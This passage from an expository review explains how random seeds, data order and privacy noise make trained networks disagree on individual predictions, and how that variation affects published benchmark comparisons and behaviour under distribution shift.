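Ambiguity stopped rising at moderate tolerances, and Apicella and colleagues infer that a fairly small group of networks already captures most of the conflicts. A simpler explanation for the image data is that there were hardly any networks left to add. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a tolerance of about 1.5 points admits nearly the whole pool, so the curve has to flatten after that even if new training runs would produce new conflicts.

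They also calculated the share of network pairs that disagreed on each test case. On several datasets, most cases were stable and a small group accounted for most of the disagreement. On the two image datasets, the disagreement was spread over more of the test cases.

The starting weights had the most influence on the tabular data, but no source of randomness clearly dominated on the images. Apicella and colleagues warn that they cannot tell what caused this difference, because they used different networks for the two kinds of data. The step size also differed, at 0.001 for the tabular data and 0.1 for the images. The results fit an earlier finding by Fort and colleagues that the order of the data matters less than the starting weights when steps are small.

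### The same answer from different features

Two networks can predict the same class for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues applied attribution methods, which score each input feature by its relevance to the prediction, to pairs of networks that agreed about a case. They calculated what share of the k most relevant features the two networks had in common. The digit images have 64 pixels, so the top 10% is about six pixels, and if three appear on both networks' lists, the overlap is 0.5.

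On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally had the lowest overlap, and they relied on different features more often even when they gave the same answer. The effect was weaker on the images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance may be one reason, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values and two lists of that length are likely to share some. But two random lists of the top 10% would share 10% of their entries on average, whatever their length, so chance alone does not explain a higher average overlap.

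Attribution scores are indirect evidence, because different attribution methods can give different results for the same network and input. A low overlap therefore does not prove that two networks compute their answers by different mechanisms, although the four methods Apicella and colleagues tried showed consistent trends. Heljakka and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the networks' internal activity. Two networks can represent an input differently and still give the same output, so agreement on a finite test set does not guarantee agreement on other inputs.

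### Noise added for privacy

Some developers add more randomness to training in order to protect the people whose records are in the training data. Training is differentially private if changing one record hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular network. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set A of possible networks,

P[T(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[T(D′) ∈ A] + δ

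where T(D) is the network that training on D produces. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If δ is zero, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 12 when ε is 2.5, and at most 1.65 when ε is 0.5. For neural networks, the usual method limits the gradient of each example and adds random noise to the result.

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this noise makes predictions more brittle. The paper begins with logistic regression, which predicts one class if a weighted sum of the features is positive and the other if it is negative. This model has a single best solution, so every run would give the same answers without the noise.

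Suppose the developer finds the best weights and then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of them. The share of runs that predict the positive class for a case x is

p = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the weighted sum without noise, divided by the length of the vector x. If m is twice σ, about 98% of runs predict the positive class, and self-consistency is 0.96. If the developer doubles the noise, the share falls to 84% and self-consistency to 0.73. A case with m close to zero is nearly a coin flip with any amount of noise.

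In an experiment on mammography data, Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regression models at each privacy level. At ε = 2.5, roughly 84% of the models correctly classified a 56-year-old patient's tumour as malignant. At ε = 0.5, which gives stronger privacy, 58% did, and the probability that two randomly chosen models agreed on the case fell from about 0.73 to 0.51.

They also trained 50 neural networks at each privacy level on CIFAR-10, treating each of the ten classes as a separate yes-or-no question. The average chance that two runs would give different answers rose from about 3% at ε = 5.59 to 5.5% at ε = 2.22. (Their disagreement score is twice this probability, so that an even split scores 1.) Accuracy also fell from 71% to 65%, so some of the extra disagreement may come from worse networks.

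To separate the two effects, they used artificial data with a known best model. Among models of similar accuracy, disagreement still depended on the privacy level, so the noise can make predictions more brittle even when it barely reduces accuracy. The results on real tabular data are harder to generalize, because the training sets had only 268 to 1,104 records, and hiding one record among so few takes relatively more noise. On a dataset of credit card applications, the most private models were barely better than guessing, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

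Kulynych and colleagues also calculated how many training runs are needed to estimate disagreement, and the calculation applies to any random training procedure. With 5,000 runs, the estimated score for one case has a 95% probability of being within 0.08 of the true score. The required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, so the same 5,000 runs would estimate the scores of 10,000 cases to within 0.15. With 50 runs, the formula guarantees only that the error for a single case is below about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual errors are usually much smaller than the formula allows.

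### Changing a few training records

Developers often make small choices about the data, such as how to fill in missing values or which cases to label. Ganesh and colleagues treat these as choices between neighbouring datasets, which have the same size but differ in a few records. They ask how such a choice affects the number of models that count as good, and therefore the ambiguity.

Suppose the Rashomon set contains every candidate model that makes at most 100 errors on 1,000 training records. The developer then replaces a record that all the candidates classify correctly with one that they all get wrong. Any model with exactly 100 errors now has 101 and drops out of the set, and no new model enters. Removing models cannot create disagreements, so ambiguity falls or stays the same. Ganesh and colleagues prove this for any single replacement in which the new record is at least as hard as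 the old one for every model in the Rashomon set before or after the change.

The result seems to contradict earlier research, which found more multiplicity on harder tasks. The difference comes from the threshold. Ganesh and colleagues use the same absolute threshold for both datasets because they argue that a developer's idea of a good model should not change with how someone filled in a missing value. If the threshold depended on the best model's loss, as in L* + t, it would rise because the best model would also make one more error, and no models would drop out.

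When more than one record changes, the proof needs assumptions that become less realistic as the number of changed records grows, so Ganesh and colleagues rely on experiments. They trained 100 models on each version of a dataset for predicting income and set a common threshold that at least 50 models met. Ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how they filled in missing values, while accuracy remained similar. Some of this difference probably comes from differences in how many models met the threshold, so it does not show that two typical models would disagree more often.

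Most of these experiments used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When Ganesh and colleagues varied which cases to label, datasets with more overlap between the classes tended to have lower ambiguity, as they had predicted. The average correlations for the income data ranged from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests and from −0.25 to −0.85 for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The researchers did not test deep networks.

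## If average accuracy hardly changes between runs, does the variation matter?

A developer could accept every churn figure so far and still see no reason to act. If all runs of a training procedure are equally accurate on new cases, the developer loses nothing by deploying whichever network finishes first. The best evidence for this view comes from Jordan, who trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds at each of four settings. The settings differed only in the number of passes through the training data, which was 0, 4, 16 or 64. (With 0 passes, the network is untrained and can only guess.)

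After 64 passes, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs. The best and worst of the 60,000 runs were 1.4 points apart. Some runs exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average.

### Lucky seeds on fresh images

Jordan tested whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks by splitting the test images into two halves of 5,000 and comparing each network's accuracy on both. The network that scored best on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, those networks were about 0.26 points above average on the first half, so nearly all of their advantage disappeared on images that weren't used to select them.

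Jordan also estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of similar images, and got a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. On a million new photographs, a typical run would make about 56,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 330 between runs. A thousand training runs on ImageNet gave almost the same estimate, 0.034 points. In these settings, a developer who retrains in the hope of finding a better network will mostly find one that happened to do well on the test set.

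### Errors as coin flips

Jordan explains the variation on the test set by the way errors combine. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. The errors are independent if knowing that a run got one image wrong says nothing about whether it got another one wrong. Each run then amounts to flipping 10,000 biased coins, one per image, and the variance of the error rate on n test images is

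(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-pass networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. A run that does well by luck on one set of images is no more likely to do well on another, because chance affects its results on the new images independently.

Jordan uses two test images to illustrate the independence of errors. Of the 60,000 runs, 36.2% classified image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the errors are independent, 21.97% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. In fact, 21.83% did, and chance could easily account for the difference.

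In the whole test set, Jordan found only five pairs of images that departed from independence by more than two points. This is limited evidence of independence, because nearly all runs classify most of the images correctly, so errors on those images can vary together only slightly. The match between the predicted and measured standard deviations is more convincing, since any widespread tendency for errors to occur together would have increased the measured one. Jordan used the slight excess of the measured value over the predicted one to estimate the standard deviation for unlimited images as √(0.149² − 0.145²), which is about 0.034, or 0.033 using unrounded values.

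### Why disagreement can equal error

A defender of single runs can also argue that we should expect disagreement between runs from a sound training procedure. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong. This is surprising, because the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. It also means that a developer can estimate the error rate by measuring disagreement on unlabelled cases.

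Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by calibration across runs. The procedure is calibrated if, for every class and every share q, the cases that a share q of the runs assign to that class really belong to it at rate q. In Jordan's example, 30–40% of the networks call each image in a group a cat, and 30–40% of those images should really be cats. This calibration concerns the share of votes among many runs, so it does not imply that any single network's confidence scores are calibrated.

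The equality has a short proof when there are two classes. It starts with the cases that a share q of runs assign to class 1 and the other runs assign to class 0.

- Two random runs disagree about each of these cases with probability 2q(1 − q), the formula for per-case disagreement given earlier.
- By calibration, a share q of these cases belong to class 1, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class 0, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability q. The expected error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

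The rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run for every value of q, so the two rates are also equal on average over all cases. For example, suppose that 80% of runs predict disease for each of 100 patients. Calibration means that 80 of them have it. Two runs disagree about each patient with probability 0.32, so they disagree about 32 patients on average. A single run, on average, misses the disease in 16 of the 80 patients who have it and wrongly finds it in 16 of the 20 who don't, for 32 errors in total.

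The equality holds for the group but not for each patient in it. In this group, 20% of runs are wrong about a sick patient and 80% are wrong about a healthy patient, yet the probability that two runs disagree is 0.32 for either patient.

### Where the equality fails

In real networks, average disagreement only approximately equals average error. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the starting weights differed, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the order of the data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. When the networks learned from different images, the figures were closer, at 34.1% and 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a measure of miscalibration across runs, but this bound is loose. With different starting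 weights, the measure was about 0.098, about three times the actual gap of 0.030.

The churn that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured was close to the error rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, churn was only 15% while the error rate was 24%, because the networks often gave the same wrong answer. A developer who estimated the ImageNet error rate from churn would have put it far too low.

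An extreme case is a procedure that always produces the same classifier. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model, which has a single best solution, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. Two such models hardly ever disagree, however many errors they make. They are also badly calibrated in the sense used here, because when one is wrong, nearly all the others give the same wrong answer.

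Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration across runs can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when a developer would most want to rely on it. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, and with labels the developer could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check needs labels. They have no theory of when calibration holds. They say developers can probably assume it on data like the training data, but the ImageNet figures suggest otherwise.

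### Predicting the spread from the error rate

Jordan uses calibration across runs to predict how much test accuracy will vary. With two classes, each case is a coin that comes up wrong with probability q or 1 − q, depending on its label. Its variance is q(1 − q) either way. The average error rate on such cases is 2q(1 − q), exactly twice as much. Averaging n independent coins divides the variance by n, so

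variance of test accuracy between runs ≈ error rate / 2n

The formula depends on several conditions:

- There are two classes, and the procedure is calibrated across runs.
- The test cases are independent draws from one source, and the result is an average over possible test sets.
- All runs have nearly the same accuracy on unlimited data. If they don't, the variance of that accuracy comes on top, multiplied by (1 − 1/n).

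Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The predicted standard deviations closely matched the measured ones (R² = 0.996). The binomial formula did much worse because it describes the effect of drawing new test cases, not of changing the seed.

With more than two classes, Jordan can prove only a minimum for the variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the ten-class networks above, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the measured value. The error rate alone does not determine the variance when there are more than two classes. In Jordan's experiments, removing data augmentation and discarding 80% of the training images each lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times higher without augmentation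 than with the smaller training set.

### The same runs, image by image

Jordan's results give a developer good reason not to worry about how the seed affects a network's accuracy, but the seed can still decide whether an individual prediction is right. Networks label image 776 correctly with 36.2% of seeds and image 796 with 60.7%. For two random runs, exactly one is right 46% of the time on image 776 and 48% of the time on image 796. Two wrong runs can also predict different wrong classes, so the self-consistency of these predictions is at most 0.54 and 0.52, close to that of a coin flip.

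The coin-flip formula also gives an estimate of how common such changes are. A standard deviation of 0.145 points is 14.5 images out of 10,000, so the variance of the number of errors is about 210. Under independence, this variance is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets image i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), which adds up to about 420 images on average. Each run is therefore right on roughly 210 images that the other gets wrong. These nearly cancel, so the two runs' scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

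Accuracy is stable because many independent changes in individual predictions average out, so we can't infer from it how many predictions change. On a million photographs, the two networks would make almost the same number of errors, but on about 42,000 photographs one would be right and the other wrong. If these were x-rays, the hospital would have no reason to prefer either network, but its choice would determine whether each affected patient's x-ray was read correctly.

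Calibration across runs does not remove the problem either. If it holds exactly, a classifier with a 5% error rate will disagree with a retrained copy of itself on 5% of cases. The runs may split because those cases are hard, and the split may correctly reflect how uncertain the answer is, but someone who receives an answer from one network cannot see that split.

### Runs that differ in quality

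Some training procedures do produce networks that differ in quality from run to run. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a two-class task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table compares them with the CIFAR-10 networks, and its last column gives the share of the test-set variance that reflects real differences in quality.

| Procedure | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited data | Share of variance that is real |
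| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

BERT-base behaves much like the fully trained image networks. Jordan picked the 15% of seeds with the best scores on the validation set (held-out cases for choosing between models), but they scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. With BERT-large, by contrast, runs that do well on the validation set also tend to do well on the test set. A bad run gets many cases wrong together, so the errors are not independent, and test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Jordan calls this a pathological instability and cites Mosbach and colleagues, who recommend raising the step size gradually at the start and then training longer with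 smaller steps.

Ending training too early, as with the 4-pass networks, can have a similar effect, and so can using too large a step size. When Jordan doubled the best step size for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance on unlimited data increased fivefold. Jordan found a further exception when the test images differed in kind from the training images.

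These exceptions matter to a dispute about whether developers should choose the seed deliberately. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that they should optimize it like any other setting, especially with pre-trained language models such as BERT. That makes sense for BERT-large but is futile for the 64-pass image networks. Developers can check whether it makes sense for their own networks by repeating Jordan's test. They would train several networks, split the held-out cases in two, and see whether the networks that score best on one half also score best on the other. Whatever the result, the score used to select a network overestimates its accuracy on new cases.

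### Luck in published comparisons

Even if no run is truly better than another, luck on the test set can mislead researchers who compare two training methods. Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 30 seconds with each of 10,000 seeds and found accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. In 500 longer runs, the mean was 90.70% and the standard deviation 0.20 points, and the spread did not narrow after accuracy stopped improving. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The best and worst seeds were between 0.37 and 0.46 points apart, although almost all of the starting weights were the same.

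Picard looked for "black swans", seeds with radically different results, and concluded that they exist and that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But chance alone could explain the range he found. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve are typically about 7.7 standard deviations apart. With his standard deviation of 0.23 points, that is 1.77 points, almost the same as the 1.82 he found. He also scored every network on the same images, so he could not see whether the best seeds would keep their lead on other images. Jordan's results suggest that most of the lead would disappear, though some of Picard's 30-second runs may really have been worse.

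Picard's warning about publication does not depend on this point. Researchers usually try many small modifications of a method before they publish. Even a modification that doesn't affect accuracy changes the course of training, so it works like a new seed. A researcher who keeps the version with the best score has therefore selected a lucky run without intending to. Picard adds that reviewers may do the same on a larger scale, because major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and good scores impress reviewers. He thinks a half-point difference on ImageNet is enough to help a paper get into a selective conference. He concludes that many of the reported gains are probably too large, though he does not claim that the published methods fail to work.

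Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variation in their five tasks was similar in size to published improvements. They then simulated researchers who declare a new method better than an old one if it leads by at least the average published improvement, which was about two standard deviations of the score. With one run per method, these researchers declared the new method better in about 10% of cases with no real difference, and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter.

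A difference counted as large enough if A would beat B in at least 75% of paired runs. For bell-shaped scores, this means a true gap of about one standard deviation. The gap observed between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. When the true gap is zero, the observed gap exceeds the threshold, twice the standard deviation of one score, about 8% of the time. When the true gap is about one standard deviation, the observed gap falls short of the threshold about 77% of the time. The size of the noise therefore accounts for almost all of the poor results of single-run comparisons.

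When the simulated researchers averaged 50 runs, they missed even more of the meaningful differences, about 90%. Averaging gives a precise estimate of the true gap, but a true gap of one standard deviation is still below a threshold of two. Averaging helps only if the researcher also lowers the threshold to suit the smaller uncertainty. Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting how often A beats B in paired runs and computing a confidence interval for that share. With this test, false alarms fell to about 5% and misses to about 30%.

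In *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies* (2023), Gundersen and colleagues repeated experiments many times with current models for time-series prediction and image classification. They similarly found that researchers can easily draw wrong conclusions when only the seed varies. Their recommendations are for comparisons where the difference between the models is small.

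### How many runs a comparison needs

The variance formula predicts how much accuracy will vary between runs. For a two-class classifier with a 5% error rate and a test set of 1,000 cases, the variance is 0.05/2,000 if Jordan's conditions hold, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who trains ten times and reports the best run therefore gains about 0.77 points by luck, and reports roughly 42 errors instead of 50. On new cases, the network's error rate would go back to 5%.

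Now suppose that another method is truly 0.3 points better. If a researcher trains each method once, the worse method will get the higher score about a third of the time. The number of runs per method that will reliably detect a true gap δ is

runs per method = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the result is 44 runs of each method.

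Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs for an easier task, detecting a method that wins 75% of paired runs. That win rate corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.5 points in this example. They also set a stricter standard, a 95% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks, and detecting a method that wins less than 55% of the time would take more than 700.

A larger test set reduces the number of runs, as the following table shows for an error rate of 5%.

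| | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.5 points | 0.16 points |
| Average gain from reporting the best of ten runs | 0.77 points | 0.24 points |
| Runs per method to detect a gap of 0.3 points | 44 | 5 |
| Standard deviation left after averaging over all seeds | 0.47 points | 0.15 points |

The last row is the error from the finite test set, which more training runs cannot reduce. If a test set happens to contain more hard cases than usual, every run scores lower on it. The binomial formula gives the total variance for one run on one random test set as 0.05 × 0.95/1,000. Subtracting the variance from changing the seed, 0.05/2,000, leaves a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points.

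Testing both methods on the same cases cancels some of this remaining error, because cases that are hard for one method are often hard for the other. If the methods struggle with unrelated cases, none of it cancels, and the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.67 points no matter how many runs a researcher averages. The 44 runs show which method does better on these 1,000 cases, but the ranking could differ on other cases.

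Bouthillier and colleagues observed this limit in practice. The variance of an average over k runs is

v/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρv

where v is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a test set or other fixed choices. As k grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρv. When they varied only the starting weights, even 100 runs were worth at most about two completely independent repetitions of the whole experiment. The example above gives the same answer, because the total variance is about 2.1 times what remains after averaging over all seeds.

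Varying the data split and all other random choices together worked much better, with no extra computation per run. The result was about as precise as two independent repetitions on some tasks and 100 on others. Bouthillier and colleagues kept the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) fixed in these runs. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters each time would have taken 1,070 hours instead of 21.

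They also recommend giving both methods the same data splits and seeds in each pair of runs. Sharing the splits removes some of the noise that comes from some test sets being harder than others. Sharing the seed probably helps little, because the difference between the methods is enough to make the two runs diverge.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, reduces the variance of benchmark results surprisingly well. Changing the seed in that paper redraws the data and the splits as well as the random choices in training, so its error bars reflect more than the variation between training runs. The error bars are also slightly too narrow. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

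### What researchers report

Few researchers train each method 44 times. In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) surveyed researchers with papers at these two leading conferences about their experiments. Studies typically reported four results per model and task, and around half used a different seed for each experiment. The answers are self-reported, and researchers who took more care may have been more willing to respond.

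Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. These included fixing a single seed and calling the result replicable, and varying only the seed and comparing methods by the resulting scores. The limits of averaging over seeds support his concern about the second use, though reporting several seeds is still better than reporting one.

Conference checklists now ask authors whether they report error bars and which sources of variation the bars cover. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports each method's average over three seeds and its best result, but no error bars or significance tests. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the method's true mean. If the methods vary equally between runs, this raises all their scores by the same amount on average and does not favor any of them. But the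 best of three runs varies more between sets of runs than their mean does, so it is a less reliable basis for comparison.

The other paper, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), is about training AI agents to do machine-learning research. It says that its compute budget does not allow repeated training runs, and that this is common for large-scale agent training. Researchers who train a two-class classifier and are also limited to one run can at least use Jordan's formula to estimate the spread in accuracy between runs from the error rate and the size of the test set. But they cannot check from a single run whether the formula's conditions hold, and the accuracy of an unstable procedure like BERT-large fine-tuning would vary far more than the formula predicts.

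## What happens to equally scoring networks on new kinds of data?

Jordan found that repeated training runs usually produce networks of nearly equal quality, but this result applies to cases that resemble the training data. Networks in use often receive different kinds of data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers call this change a distribution shift. After a shift, networks with the same test score can differ in overall accuracy as well as in individual predictions.

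### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the average loss on the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many networks f with similar, near-optimal values of R(f). These networks form a set like a Rashomon set, but limited to networks the procedure could produce. Underspecification becomes a problem when these networks behave differently on data from another distribution. An ordinary test set is drawn from P, so the test score cannot distinguish them.

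Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 4.5%. If gradient descent fits the model to early data, the starting value of D determines the forecast.

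Networks can fail after a shift for another reason, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to circle the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs did not show, so the most accurate network on those photographs would have to use the ink. In that case, every training run should fail in much the same way on unmarked lesions. When the training procedure is underspecified, a network can score equally well with or without the misleading feature, and different runs can fail in different ways.

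### How the seed selects a feature

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, a 2025 paper, divides the features of an input into core and spurious ones. Core features have the same relationship to the label in training and in use, while spurious features' relationship to the label changes. In a tissue sample, the shape of the cells might be a core feature and the colour of the stain a spurious one.

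A small example shows how the seed can determine the choice between them. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ both equal the label in every training case. The network predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since x₁ = x₂ throughout training, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so the gradient is the same for both weights. Every step therefore changes them by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value.

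Suppose training ends with w₁ + w₂ = 1, and on the new data x₁ still equals the label but x₂ is set by a coin flip. When the two features agree, every network predicts correctly. When they conflict, the output is (w₁ − w₂)x₁, which has the correct sign only if w₁ started out larger than w₂. So although all the networks score perfectly on ordinary test cases, about half of all seeds give 100% accuracy on the new data and the rest give 50%.

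Features in real data are rarely tied so exactly, but misleading ones are common. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts that other researchers have found in trained networks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that gradient descent can lead linear classifiers to use a spurious feature even in tasks that are easy to learn without it.

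### Stress tests on photographs

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests, which check a specific requirement that the ordinary test score does not cover. They describe three designs:

- A stratified test compares accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added blur.
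- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as "a man" to "a woman" in a sentence, and compares the outputs.

Researchers train several networks that usually differ only in their seeds, confirm that their ordinary scores are nearly equal, and run the stress tests on each one. They then check whether the stress-test scores vary widely, whether the ordinary scores predict this variation, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the networks.

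The image recognition experiments used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The corrupted images are ImageNet validation photographs at the highest level of distortion, and ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

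| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points by the coin-flip formula, but the measured value was 2.4. Some runs therefore really are better at recognizing pixelated photographs, and their scores on ordinary images did not clearly indicate which ones.

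Individual predictions also became more brittle. Churn rose from 24.5% on ordinary photographs from the classes that also appear in ObjectNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and from 9.4% to 25.3% for BiT. As on ordinary ImageNet photographs, churn on ObjectNet was well below the error rates of 74% and 48%.

### Real differences between runs

Jordan also used 1,000 networks of a smaller design, ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, to test whether runs differ in quality when the kind of data changes. The table shows the estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs if they were tested on unlimited images of each kind.

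| Kind of image | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- |
| Main ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times that on the main validation set, but two runs would still typically differ by only about 0.3 points on sketches. It would take about 50 runs to find a pair more than one point apart. These differences are real but much smaller than those on pixelated photographs, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of shift.

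One possible cause is that sketches contain features that were absent from the training photographs. Jordan cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that such shifts make a logistic regression model's behaviour depend more on its starting weights. In logistic regression, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its feature. If a feature is zero in every training case, its weight receives no gradient and keeps its random starting value, unless the developer also shrinks all weights during training. That weight has no effect until the feature appears in new data. Jordan's results fit this theory, but Jordan did not test the mechanism directly.

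### Eye images, skin images and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues found mixed evidence in medicine. They fine-tuned ten networks with different seeds to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

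The AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set, but the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. If errors were independent, this difference alone would make the spread about 3.6 times larger. D'Amour and colleagues report a significance test (p = 0.007), but it tests only whether the two spreads are equal, so it does not seem to rule out this explanation. More persuasive evidence comes from two of the networks, whose probabilities were about equally well calibrated on every familiar camera but clearly differed in calibration on the new one.

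The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To see whether small group sizes could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues randomly reassigned the skin types among the images and recalculated the spread. Chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four groups they tested. In the fourth, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. At least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance. The researchers call the results exploratory.

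Tests on hospital records gave a clearer result. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three network designs and records from 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests, but when a test is done and which others are ordered with it depend partly on hospital routine. To check whether the networks relied on this routine, the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant.

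Performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seeds reacted very differently to the altered records, and most of the decisions that changed in one network were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time information performed just as well on ordinary data, so the networks did not need the time of day to predict accurately, but some of them depended on it heavily.

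### One hundred BERT networks and one grammatical test

The largest differences in accuracy come from language tasks. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pre-trained weights. The seed determined only the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

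All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and two networks disagreed on 6.9% of cases on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on the training data, where the first sentence tends to imply the second if they share many words. But it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

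The table shows accuracy on pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

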